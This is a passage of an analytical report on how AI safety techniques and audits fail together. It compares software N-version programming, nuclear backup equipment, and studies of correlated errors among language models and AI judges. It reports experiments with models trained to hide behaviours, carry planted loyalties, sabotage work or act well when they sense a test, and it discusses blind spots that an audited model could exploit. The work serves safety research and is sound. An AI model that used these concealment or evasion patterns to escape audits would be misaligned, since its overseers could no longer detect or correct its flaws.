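The entries are judgements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. A few have experimental support. For instance, researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models that had already undergone RLHF. Others rest on analogy, such as comparing people judging a debate among superintelligent systems to gorillas judging a debate among people. The "holds" entry for debate against early deception relies on proofs that honest debaters can win under idealised assumptions.

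The text and the table also disagree in places, and the published version keeps the discrepancies. In the table, iterated amplification does not fail under deception or collusion, but according to the text, AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, which weakens the case for counting it among the techniques with the fewest. The text also counts capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table marks this as "unclear". The discussion describes early deception as representation engineering's only weakness among the failure modes it compares with debate's, but in the table the technique also fails under dangerous generalisation.

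Even a correct table would not show how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated, because it has the same "fails" entry whether a condition defeats a technique always or only sometimes. Suppose a condition that can defeat two techniques has a 20% chance of occurring. When it occurs, each technique fails 30% of the time, independently of the other, and neither fails otherwise. Each then fails 6% of the time overall, and both fail together 1.8% of the time. That is five times the 0.36% expected if the failures were independent, but less than a third of the 6% expected if they were perfectly correlated.

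Two techniques can also fail together without sharing a failure mode if the conditions that defeat them occur at the same time. Early deception defeats representation engineering, and collusion defeats debate. Models that deceive their developers seem more likely than others to collude. If the chance of early deception is 20% and deceptive models collude half the time, there is a 10% chance that both conditions occur, and both techniques may then fail. No column of the table shows this risk. An intelligent adversary might also bring about several conditions on purpose, and some critics think this possibility makes this kind of analysis irrelevant.

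The table also doesn't show how likely each failure mode is. Suppose that at most one of the conditions occurs, and that every technique with the corresponding failure mode then fails. If dangerous generalisation has a 30% chance and each other condition has a 1% chance, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation fail together 35% of the time, and debate and representation engineering 30% of the time, so choosing the complementary pair makes little difference. If dangerous generalisation has a 1% chance and each other condition has a 6% chance, the joint failure rates are 31% and 1%.

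Much therefore depends on how well alignment training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often models made by the AI company Anthropic took a harmful action, such as blackmail, when placed in a fictional ethical dilemma. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas cut the rate from 22% to 15%, and examples with better reasoning cut it to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas, brought the same improvement on the test and did better in a broader assessment. Generalisation thus depends on the training examples as well as the technique, but the table has only one entry per technique.

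OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result for midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning. One model's behaviour in realistic chat and agent tests showed no substantial difference whether OpenAI had midtrained it on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Training that fails to carry over to new situations provides no protection there, though this is less alarming than training that carries over in a harmful way.

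Paul Christiano, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center, also expects alignment techniques to fail together. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes current efforts to shape how models generalise as "very correlated with one another", because very capable models may learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. The essay argues for his own centre's alternative approach.

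### Applying the method to kinds of audit

Dung and Mai considered only techniques that make a system safe through its training or design. They left out safety evaluations, monitoring and governance, though they expect these to be useful in a stack because they work so differently. An analyst can apply the same method to audits by asking when each kind fails to find a flaw.

Behavioural tests examine how a model responds to prompts. Inspection of internals examines the activity inside its network. A review of training data looks for examples that could have taught the model something harmful. A review of company practice uses records and interviews to find out how the developer built and tested the model.

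Behavioural tests and training-data reviews can miss different flaws. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a hidden loyalty to a politician. Behavioural tests mostly missed it, but a review of the training data caught it.

A data review can catch a flaw like that because the planted examples look harmful, but it does worse when each example looks innocent. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on advice that was appropriate in its setting, such as telling researchers to preserve and share their data. An AI judge had screened the training examples and removed the few that looked misaligned. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data, and their rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 12%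 and 31%. On a general test of misalignment, they gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. A data review and a general behavioural test would both have missed the flaw, but a test aimed at privacy would have found it.

Reviewing a dataset on its own can miss a flaw that appears only when developers combine that dataset with another. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, written in reply to prompts with other names or no name. A model trained on the mixture replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Behavioural tests that never used the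 name would also have missed the flaw. Answering in German is harmless, but a similar experiment with examples of cheating on tasks raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the model was given the prompt that accompanied those examples.

A review of company practice may help where inspecting the data's content does not. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training a model on another model's paraphrases increased its preference for dolphins by 18 to 19 percentage points, even when the text contradicted that preference. Filtering the text for content did not prevent this. Auditors might do better to find out which model wrote the training data and examine that model directly, although the paper did not test this.

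Concealment by a model can weaken both behavioural tests and inspection of its internals. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Tools for inspecting internals helped an AI auditor with some of the easier models but not with those trained more strongly against confession, where some of the gains from better prompting tools also disappeared. A model that can recognise it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, could also behave well throughout the test. The researcher Neel Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that a Claude model did this.

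The choice of test scenarios also matters. In one configuration, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor transcripts from a standard set of scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. The auditor identified the hidden behaviour in 30.9% of runs with the transcripts and 35.5% without them. The transcripts raised its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on models that deferred too much to users, but lowered them from 60 to 37 on models with a hidden concern for animal welfare. Two behavioural tests can therefore have quite different blind spots, which a table of audit kinds does not show.

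Auditors can also collect the evidence they need and then overlook it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran an automated audit on five models, including three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The audit's summary and average scores pointed to only one of the three, because thousands of other conversations obscured the incriminating ones. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all three. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that other tools sometimes turned up useful evidence that their AI auditor then failed to use.

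The table sets the four kinds of audit against seven failure modes. Entries without a source are judgements.

| Failure mode | Behavioural tests | Inspection of internals | Review of training data | Review of company practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw shows only in rare conditions | Fails: Lamerton and Roger | Unclear: judgement | Holds if examples look harmful: Lamerton and Roger | Unclear: judgement |
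| Harmless-looking data causes the flaw | Fails unless targeted: Bakman and colleagues | Unclear: judgement | Fails: Bakman and colleagues, Clarke and colleagues | Unclear: *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* |
| The model conceals the flaw | Weakened: Sheshadri and colleagues | Weakened: Sheshadri and colleagues | Holds: judgement | Holds: judgement |
| The developer trains on cases like the test | Fails: Kutasov and colleagues | Unclear: judgement | Holds: judgement | Holds: judgement |
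| The developer's records are incomplete | Holds: judgement | Holds: judgement | Fails: judgement | Fails: judgement |
| Nobody thinks to look for the danger | Fails: Sheshadri and colleagues | Fails: judgement | Fails: judgement | Fails: judgement |
| The auditor overlooks evidence already collected | Fails: Treutlein and colleagues | Fails: Sheshadri and colleagues | Fails: judgement | Fails: judgement |

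Of the 28 entries, 17 are judgements. Six of these concern reviews of company practice and only one concerns behavioural tests, so the table is weakest on reviews of company practice, which have the least experimental evidence. Some judgements depend on conditions. A model cannot hide what is in its training data unless it helped to write or filter that data. Behavioural tests can work without the developer's records, but only if the developer gives auditors the same model that it releases. Inspecting a model's internals may miss a flaw that appears only in rare conditions, because the auditor still has to choose which prompts to run during the inspection.

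By this analysis, a review of training data complements behavioural tests better than inspection of internals does, because concealment can weaken both behavioural tests and inspection. A data review can also reveal that the developer trained on cases like those in the test, while behavioural tests can find flaws that the review misses because the records are incomplete. But general behavioural tests and a data review can both miss a flaw caused by harmless-looking data.

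The last two failure modes defeat all four kinds of audit. A fifth kind would help little if its auditors worked from the same list of dangers or if nobody read beyond the summaries. A second team with a different list might find more, even with the same methods.

Sharing findings between audits could also reduce joint failures. A data reviewer might not foresee that advice about research data would affect how a model treats private data, but could give the testers a reason to test privacy by telling them that the training set contained a thousand examples of that advice. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a reviewer who noticed the name Michael could have asked the testers to include it in their prompts, although such a common name would be easy to overlook.

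## Evidence from independently written software and backup safety systems

Software engineers faced the stacking problem in the 1970s, when some hoped to make critical systems safer by writing the same program several times. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to one specification, and the system runs them all on every input and uses the majority answer. This makes the system more reliable only if the teams make different mistakes. Engineers could test whether they did by running the programs millions of times and counting how often they failed together.

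### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known check is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1985; published in a journal in January 1986). At two American universities, 27 graduate and senior undergraduate students each wrote their own version of a Pascal program without communicating with one another. The program had to read a set of radar points, check 15 conditions on their geometry and decide whether to launch a missile at an incoming threat.

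The students tested their own programs first. Each program then had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. The cases were different for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on the same million inputs, chosen to resemble real use. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on 0.9%. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. The actual number was 1,255, nearly ten times as many. The expected figure has a standard deviation of about 11, so Knight and Leveson could easily reject independence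 at the 99% confidence level.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that a few kinds of fault, mostly in particular geometric calculations, caused most of the shared failures. The faults themselves often differed. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes programs that failed on the same inputs because of seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the code. The programs all had to perform the calculation that those inputs required. This fits the difficulty model, in which some cases are harder than others for everyone.

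The structure of the task may also have contributed to the shared failures. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an effect called error masking. The missile program combines many conditions with a logical "or", so one true condition can hide a mistake in another, and the mistake shows only when all the other conditions are false. Since every program receives the same input, hidden mistakes tend to appear in several programs at once. Bishop estimates that masking could raise the number of shared failures in this program to between ten and a hundred times the number expected if the programs failed independently, and he suspects that the missile task is close to a worst case.

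### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote them as calling the development process casual and the programmers "classroom programmers". The critics also considered 200 test cases far too few and thought a six-page specification for a program of a few hundred lines left little room for different designs.

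Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 cases were only a screen applied after the students' own testing. The students' programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates, though Knight and Leveson conceded that one of those experiments may have used unusually difficult inputs. Their specification was short because it described what the program should do but not how to do it. The experiment the critics preferred had a 64-page specification that prescribed algorithms, and Knight and Leveson thought this made the six resulting designs practically identical.

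The critics also argued that their stricter method had produced different results. In the six-program UCLA experiment, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, since programs with different faults can fail on the same input. They found no evidence that anyone had tested whether the UCLA programs failed independently. A NASA-sponsored team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, did run that test on programs developed by a similar method, and rejected independence.

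Differences in background did not prevent shared failures either. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. Failures in a program by a participant with more than ten years of professional experience coincided with failures in a program by a student with none.

Another objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a group as failing when most of its programs were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed and a voter could have detected the disagreement. They argued that a system that gives no answer has still failed. That is fair for an aircraft in flight, but a reactor can safely shut down when its programs disagree.

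Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence. They claimed only that the assumption failed for this one problem, and their critics had no test that contradicted this. The critics may still have been right that a stricter process reduces shared faults. Bishop reports that two later experiments with such a process each produced only two similar faults, none of which appeared in more than two programs. Knight and Leveson's programs had eight similar faults, one of which appeared in four programs. But the later experiments involved six and twelve programs instead of 27, so teams had fewer opportunities to make the same mistake.

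### How much redundancy still helped

A group of programs can fail together more often than independence predicts and still be much safer than one program. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculated the average failure rate for all possible groups of three programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment. A majority vote failed on about 37 inputs per million, compared with 698 for a single program. This is a 19-fold reduction, but it would have been nearly 500-fold if the programs had failed independently at the same average rate.

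The NASA experiment gave a wider range of results. In 1985, 20 teams at four universities each wrote a program to estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which might have failed. The specification contained errors, and the teams asked an average of 150 questions each. In more than 900,000 tests, a majority vote of three programs did between 2 and 64 times better than one program, depending on how many sensors had failed. Bishop puts the average improvement at only a factor of four. Depending on conditions, between 60% and 80% of the groups of three masked every failure, while one group in ten reduced failures by 20% or less. A developer with only three programs would not have known which kind of group it had.

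Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, repeated the exercise with 34 student teams in Hong Kong in 2002. Michael Lyu had been one of Knight and Leveson's critics. This time the teams worked from a corrected specification, and 30 of the 34 programs passed all 100,000 tests. Only 57 inputs caused two programs to fail, and none caused three to fail. The four faulty programs' failure rates predict about 63 such inputs if the programs failed independently, so the total was close to what independence predicts. But one pair failed together on 25 inputs, where independence predicts about eight, and another pair never failed together, where it predicts about 17.

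Cai and colleagues report that a majority vote among three programs was 900 to 20,000 times more reliable than one program, which looks too high. They divide the 57 shared failures by the number of possible groups of three, as if each failure affected only one group, but any two of the 34 programs belong to 32 such groups. With that correction, their counts give an improvement of about 460 times, still far larger than in the earlier experiments.

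Some mistakes recurred among teams working 17 years apart on different continents. Eleven of the American teams and four of the Hong Kong teams forgot to cut the sensor readings to 12 bits. Thirteen Hong Kong teams made the same error in the display, one of the easiest parts of the program. Easy work can also produce shared mistakes, because people skimp on checking what looks simple.

Better programs do not necessarily gain more from voting. The software researcher Les Hatton argued that three ordinary programs would beat one excellent program, and that this advantage would grow as the programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues tested the idea by removing the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs one at a time. The improvement from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold, then rose unevenly to as much as 92-fold. In the NASA data, the improvement was smallest under conditions where single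 programs were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that it is very difficult to predict which pattern will apply.

### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it easy to write the same program many times. In the 2026 study, Ron and colleagues gave the original missile specification to AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a 200-case screen, and the researchers then tested these on a million random inputs.

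Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The main cause was a geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three. That circle is larger than necessary when the points form a triangle with one very wide angle. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents. The published figures are consistent with 18 programs failing on the same 419 inputs.

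Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting helped much less with the common mistake. If 18 of the 48 programs share it, a randomly chosen program has a 37.5% chance of having it, and a random group of three has about a 31% chance of including at least two programs with it, which is enough to decide the vote.

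The table compares the results of the four experiments, with failures given per million inputs.

| Experiment | Programs | Average failures, one program | Average failures, majority of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile program, US students, 1980s | 27 | 698 | 37 | 19 times |
| Sensor program, US teams, 1985 | 20 | 38 to 28,928 | 17 to 2,400 | 2 to 64 times |
| Sensor program, Hong Kong teams, 2002 | 34 | 1,391 | 3 | About 460 times |
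| Missile program, AI coding agents, 2026 | 48 | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

A broader experiment found that changing the model matters much more than changing the prompt. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming-contest problems to twelve models, none among the largest, using five programming languages and three prompt styles. About 66% of program pairs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would explain, as did 72% on tests of extreme inputs, such as the largest size allowed.

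Majority voting among three programs raised average reliability from 88% to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. Both gains were a little over 40% of what independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the share was about a quarter. The best pair of models reached 97%, compared with 98% for the best single model. Under majority voting, weaker programs can outvote a stronger one.

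Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them contained the same underlying mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Different failures on a modest set of tests are therefore weak evidence that two programs, or two auditors, rely on different reasoning.

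### Why testing cannot confirm independence

These experiments could detect correlation because the programs failed together often enough to observe. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, showed that the same approach cannot confirm independence in the systems that most need it. A flight-control system might be required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If it just met that requirement, engineers running ten copies continuously would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure.

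Independence seems to offer a shortcut. If three programs each fail on one input in a million and a majority decides, the chance that at least two fail on a given input is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

At one input per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Engineers can measure the one-in-a-million rate with a feasible amount of testing and calculate the rest. Without independence, however, the exact formula is

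P(system fails) = P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2P(all three fail)

The system fails at least as often as any two of its programs fail together. To show that it is safe enough, engineers must show that each pair almost never fails together, and measuring such rare events directly takes as long as testing the whole system. If they know only each program's failure rate, the system's chance of failing in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

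A long test without shared failures does not prove that programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, two of them would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no shared failure. Engineers might then conclude that the programs were independent and overestimate the system's safety by a factor of several hundred. Experiments can refute independence when the correlation is large, but they cannot confirm it at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli concluded that any claim of independence at those rates must rest on extrapolation or some other kind of reasoning.

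Audits of AI systems are currently far less reliable than this, so evaluators can still learn a lot from testing them. If an evaluator plants 300 flaws and two audits never both miss the same one, the evaluator can be 95% confident that their joint failure rate on such flaws is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million planted flaws.

### Backup equipment and the beta-factor model

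Pumps and generators fail from wear as well as from design mistakes, so engineers can guard against many failures by installing spares. Spares don't help when a common cause, such as a flood, contaminated fuel or the same maintenance error on each machine, disables them all. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's risk analysts, covers three models of such failures, the simplest of which is the beta-factor model.

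Let Q be the probability that one unit fails when the plant needs it. The model attributes a fraction β of this probability to common causes that disable all the units at once, and the rest to causes that affect each unit separately. For n units,

P(all fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the first stays the same. Suppose each unit fails 1% of the time and β is 5%.

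| Number of units | All fail, β = 5% | All fail, independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.059% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.0501% | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 0.0500% | 0.000001% |

The second unit makes total failure about 17 times less likely. The third lowers the risk by another 15%, and the fourth does almost nothing, because the risk is already close to the floor of βQ, or 0.05%. The formula has the same form as the floor for AI auditors that share components with the system they examine. When failures are rare, β almost equals the correlation ρ between two units' failures.

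The model assumes that a common cause always disables every unit. In practice, a common cause may disable only two of four units, so US nuclear analysts mostly use the alpha-factor model, which assigns separate fractions to failures of exactly one unit, exactly two units, and so on.

Engineers who lack data of their own often assume a β of between 1% and 10%. The nuclear industry can draw on data instead, because plants have reported equipment failures for decades. The NRC's *CCF Parameter Estimates* uses those reports to count common-cause failures. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses US records from 2006 to 2020 to estimate the risk of such failures for many kinds of pump, valve, generator and circuit breaker.

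Even these records sometimes contain too little data. Auxiliary feedwater pumps help cool a reactor when its main water supply fails, and some run on steam turbines. Only five US reactors have two or more of these turbine-driven pumps. In 15 years, Ma and Kvarfordt found no common-cause failures among them, and at most one independent failure in each category they counted. Their estimates therefore stayed at or close to the values they had assumed before looking at the data. They suggest that analysts could use figures for other equipment instead.

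Ma and Kvarfordt also corrected an error in their earlier count, which had included reactors with only one turbine-driven pump. A lone pump can fail independently but can't have a common-cause failure, so including lone pumps would tend to make the estimate of β too low. A similar error could occur if someone estimated how often audits fail together from a database in which most systems had had only one audit.

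The Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan shows how a common cause can disable redundant equipment, even when the units differ. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the nuclear plant off from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the plant, which was designed for far lower waves. Only one of the thirteen emergency generators could still supply power. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

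Most of the generators needed seawater for cooling, but three were air-cooled and stood in different places from the rest. The water did not disable these three directly, but it flooded the switchgear that connected two of them to the reactors, which made them useless. The third kept powering two reactors that were shut down at the time, and both survived. The different designs and locations helped only where the connection to the reactors also survived.

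### What carries over to audits

Both students and language models made the same mistakes when they worked separately, so keeping auditors apart is unlikely to make their misses independent. The programmers also shared a specification, which was another source of common faults. In a German experiment on reactor software that Bishop describes, the specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found, and for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the individual mistakes but few of the shared ones. Similarly, if auditors work from a common list of dangers, then as their technique improves, their remaining misses could come mainly from gaps in the list.

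Something similar to error masking can happen in audits. If a developer's output filter blocks harmful answers while several auditors test a model, they may all miss the same flaw in the model. If the developer then switches the filter off, the flaw will show up in all their tests at once. Giving one auditor access to the unfiltered model would make their misses less correlated than hiring another auditor to test it through the filter.

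The improvement figures do not apply directly to audits, partly because most of the experiments used majority votes. Audits can instead use a 1-out-of-n rule, under which one audit's alarm is enough. The coding agents' common mistake wins a majority vote in about 31% of groups of three programs, but all three programs have it in only about 5%. Under the 1-out-of-n rule, adding a weak auditor cannot increase the number of missed flaws, because an audit that finds nothing cannot cancel another's alarm, but it may add false alarms.

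Audits also have much higher miss rates than these programs, which raises the floor in the beta-factor formula. If each audit misses 40% of flaws and β is 25%, the floor is 10%.

Programs and pumps do not try to evade inspection, so failure rates from random tests and a β from equipment records do not account for deliberate exploitation of a blind spot. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, and only about 0.13% of them made several programs fail at once, but an attacker who knew about those inputs could use them every time. Similarly, a blind spot that rarely matters in ordinary use could matter constantly if an attacker, a dishonest developer or the audited model itself exploited it.

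Engineers also have failure counts that auditors of AI systems lack. Knight and Leveson could compare every output with that of a reference program, and nuclear plant operators learn that a generator has failed when it does not start. An auditor who misses a flaw writes a clean report, and may learn of the mistake only if the flaw later causes visible harm or another auditor finds it. Estimating a β for audits would therefore require planted flaws, because even years of clean reports would not be enough.

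## Experiments with several auditors examining the same AI model

Researchers have two ways to measure how often AI auditors fail together. Some give many language models the same questions and count the mistakes the models share. Others plant a flaw in a model, or in work that auditors must check, and record which auditors find it. Question sets provide far more data, but answering exam questions is only a rough stand-in for auditing.

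### How often language models make the same mistakes

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses published answers from 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and from 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average pair did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

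This measure leaves out how often both models err on the same question in the first place. For audits that is the more important figure, because two auditors who miss the same flaw have failed together whatever each of them wrote instead. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that covers right and wrong answers alike:

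κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probability each model gives to every option. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the observed pair, if they spread their wrong answers evenly. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. If two audits report only whether a flaw is present and have the same miss rate, κ equals the correlation ρ. For example, if two audits each miss 10% of flaws, and 3.7% of flaws escape both, the audits agree on 87.4% of flaws. Chance agreement is 82%, so κ is (87.4 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.3.

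Later studies mostly report the ordinary correlation between errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. But once the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question, the remaining errors in its separate answers were almost uncorrelated, as Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model predicts.

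Asking one model to judge the same thing repeatedly adds little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeat votes by Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised one Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Other studies compared different models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers AI judges that pick the better of two answers, *SynthAVE* (2026) covers judges that check product labels for online shops, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

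| Task | Same model, repeated | Same family | Different families or developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimates | 0.91 | No clear difference from other pairs | 0.59 for different models in general |
| Judging answers, repeat votes | 0.66 to 0.97 | – | – |
| Judging answers, leading models | – | 0.40 (Gemini) | 0.42 |
| Checking product labels | – | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Forecasting | – | – | 0.77 |

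The forecasting figure is probably the least relevant to audits, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But such events affect people too, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites a typical correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

### What predicts shared mistakes

Choosing auditors from different companies only partly prevents shared mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 points on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on the Hugging Face questions. Pairs with no obvious connection still usually agreed much more than chance would explain. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no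 public link between them.

More accurate models also make more similar mistakes. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement on wrong answers was about 14 points higher on Helm and 5 points higher on the Hugging Face questions. Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers.

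Errors in the answer key could produce some of this pattern. If the key is wrong, the best models will all give the right answer and all appear to have made the same mistake. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit of the answer key flagged 5.5% of questions as possibly mislabelled. Removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so mislabelling explains little of the correlation there. Goel and colleagues found only a slight rise in similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain their trend.

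Differences in capability may matter more than differences in developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an error correlation of 0.07 between paired leading and open-weight models, the latter being models anyone can download. The six leading judges had an average correlation of 0.44 with one another, so by the formula from survey sampling they were worth about 1.9 independent votes.

The earlier finding about nine judges from seven families comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. A shared tendency to wrongly choose the label "contradiction" accounted for about half of the mistakes on those items.

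Correlations between pairs can badly understate how often a whole group fails at once, as in the earlier example of ten audits. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.46. A standard statistical model fitted to that figure predicts that all 15 will be wrong on 0.11% of questions. All 15 were actually wrong on 3.3% (16 of 480), and a gap remained when the researchers kept only one model from each developer.

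Shared mistakes hurt a majority vote more than a 1-out-of-n rule. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Exam answers alone don't show which model is right, whereas an auditor who finds a flaw can often demonstrate it, so a lone correct auditor is more likely to prevail than a lone correct model.

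### Using one model to audit another

An AI auditor that shares the audited model's mistakes will tend to approve them. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model as a judge, with its answers serving as the answer key for other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The overstatement was especially large for models from the judge's own company.

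Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on the answers of 39 models and found that all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%. Similarity and score were still correlated after the researchers allowed for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. They did not show that similarity causes the favouritism, because they could not make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

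A test on computer code shows that the effect of a shared developer is hard to isolate. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 write short programs. Dong kept 110 that passed the tests shown to Haiku but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. Over eight readings of each program, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 30.0% of the defective programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also from Anthropic, blocked 3.6% of the defective programs and 3.3% of the correct ones.

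The order reverses if every reported problem counts, including those the auditor considered too minor to block a program, so the result is weaker evidence of leniency towards a related model than it first appears. By that standard, Sonnet flagged 59.1% of the defective programs and Terra 34.5%, although Sonnet also flagged more of the correct ones. Sonnet seldom rated the problems it found in defective programs as serious, so its low score as an auditor depended largely on its threshold for blocking a program.

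A weaker auditor can help if it has different blind spots. The leading judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were wrong 11% of the time on average, so two of them with a correlation of 0.42 would both be wrong about 5.3% of the time. Replacing the second with an open-weight judge, at a correlation of 0.07, would lower this figure if the new judge was wrong less than about 38% of the time. However, replacing it with a coin toss would give a similar figure, 5.5%, because a coin is right half the time however hard the question is. Random answers like these help only if someone can tell which ones are right.

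### Repeating an audit or mixing auditors

Repeating an AI audit finds more flaws, but far fewer than the same number of independent audits would. In Dong's experiment, Terra blocked 10.7% of the defective programs in one reading and 30.0% in eight. Eight independent readings with the same success rate would have caught about 60%. The eighth reading still added almost 2 percentage points, so the detection rate had not levelled off.

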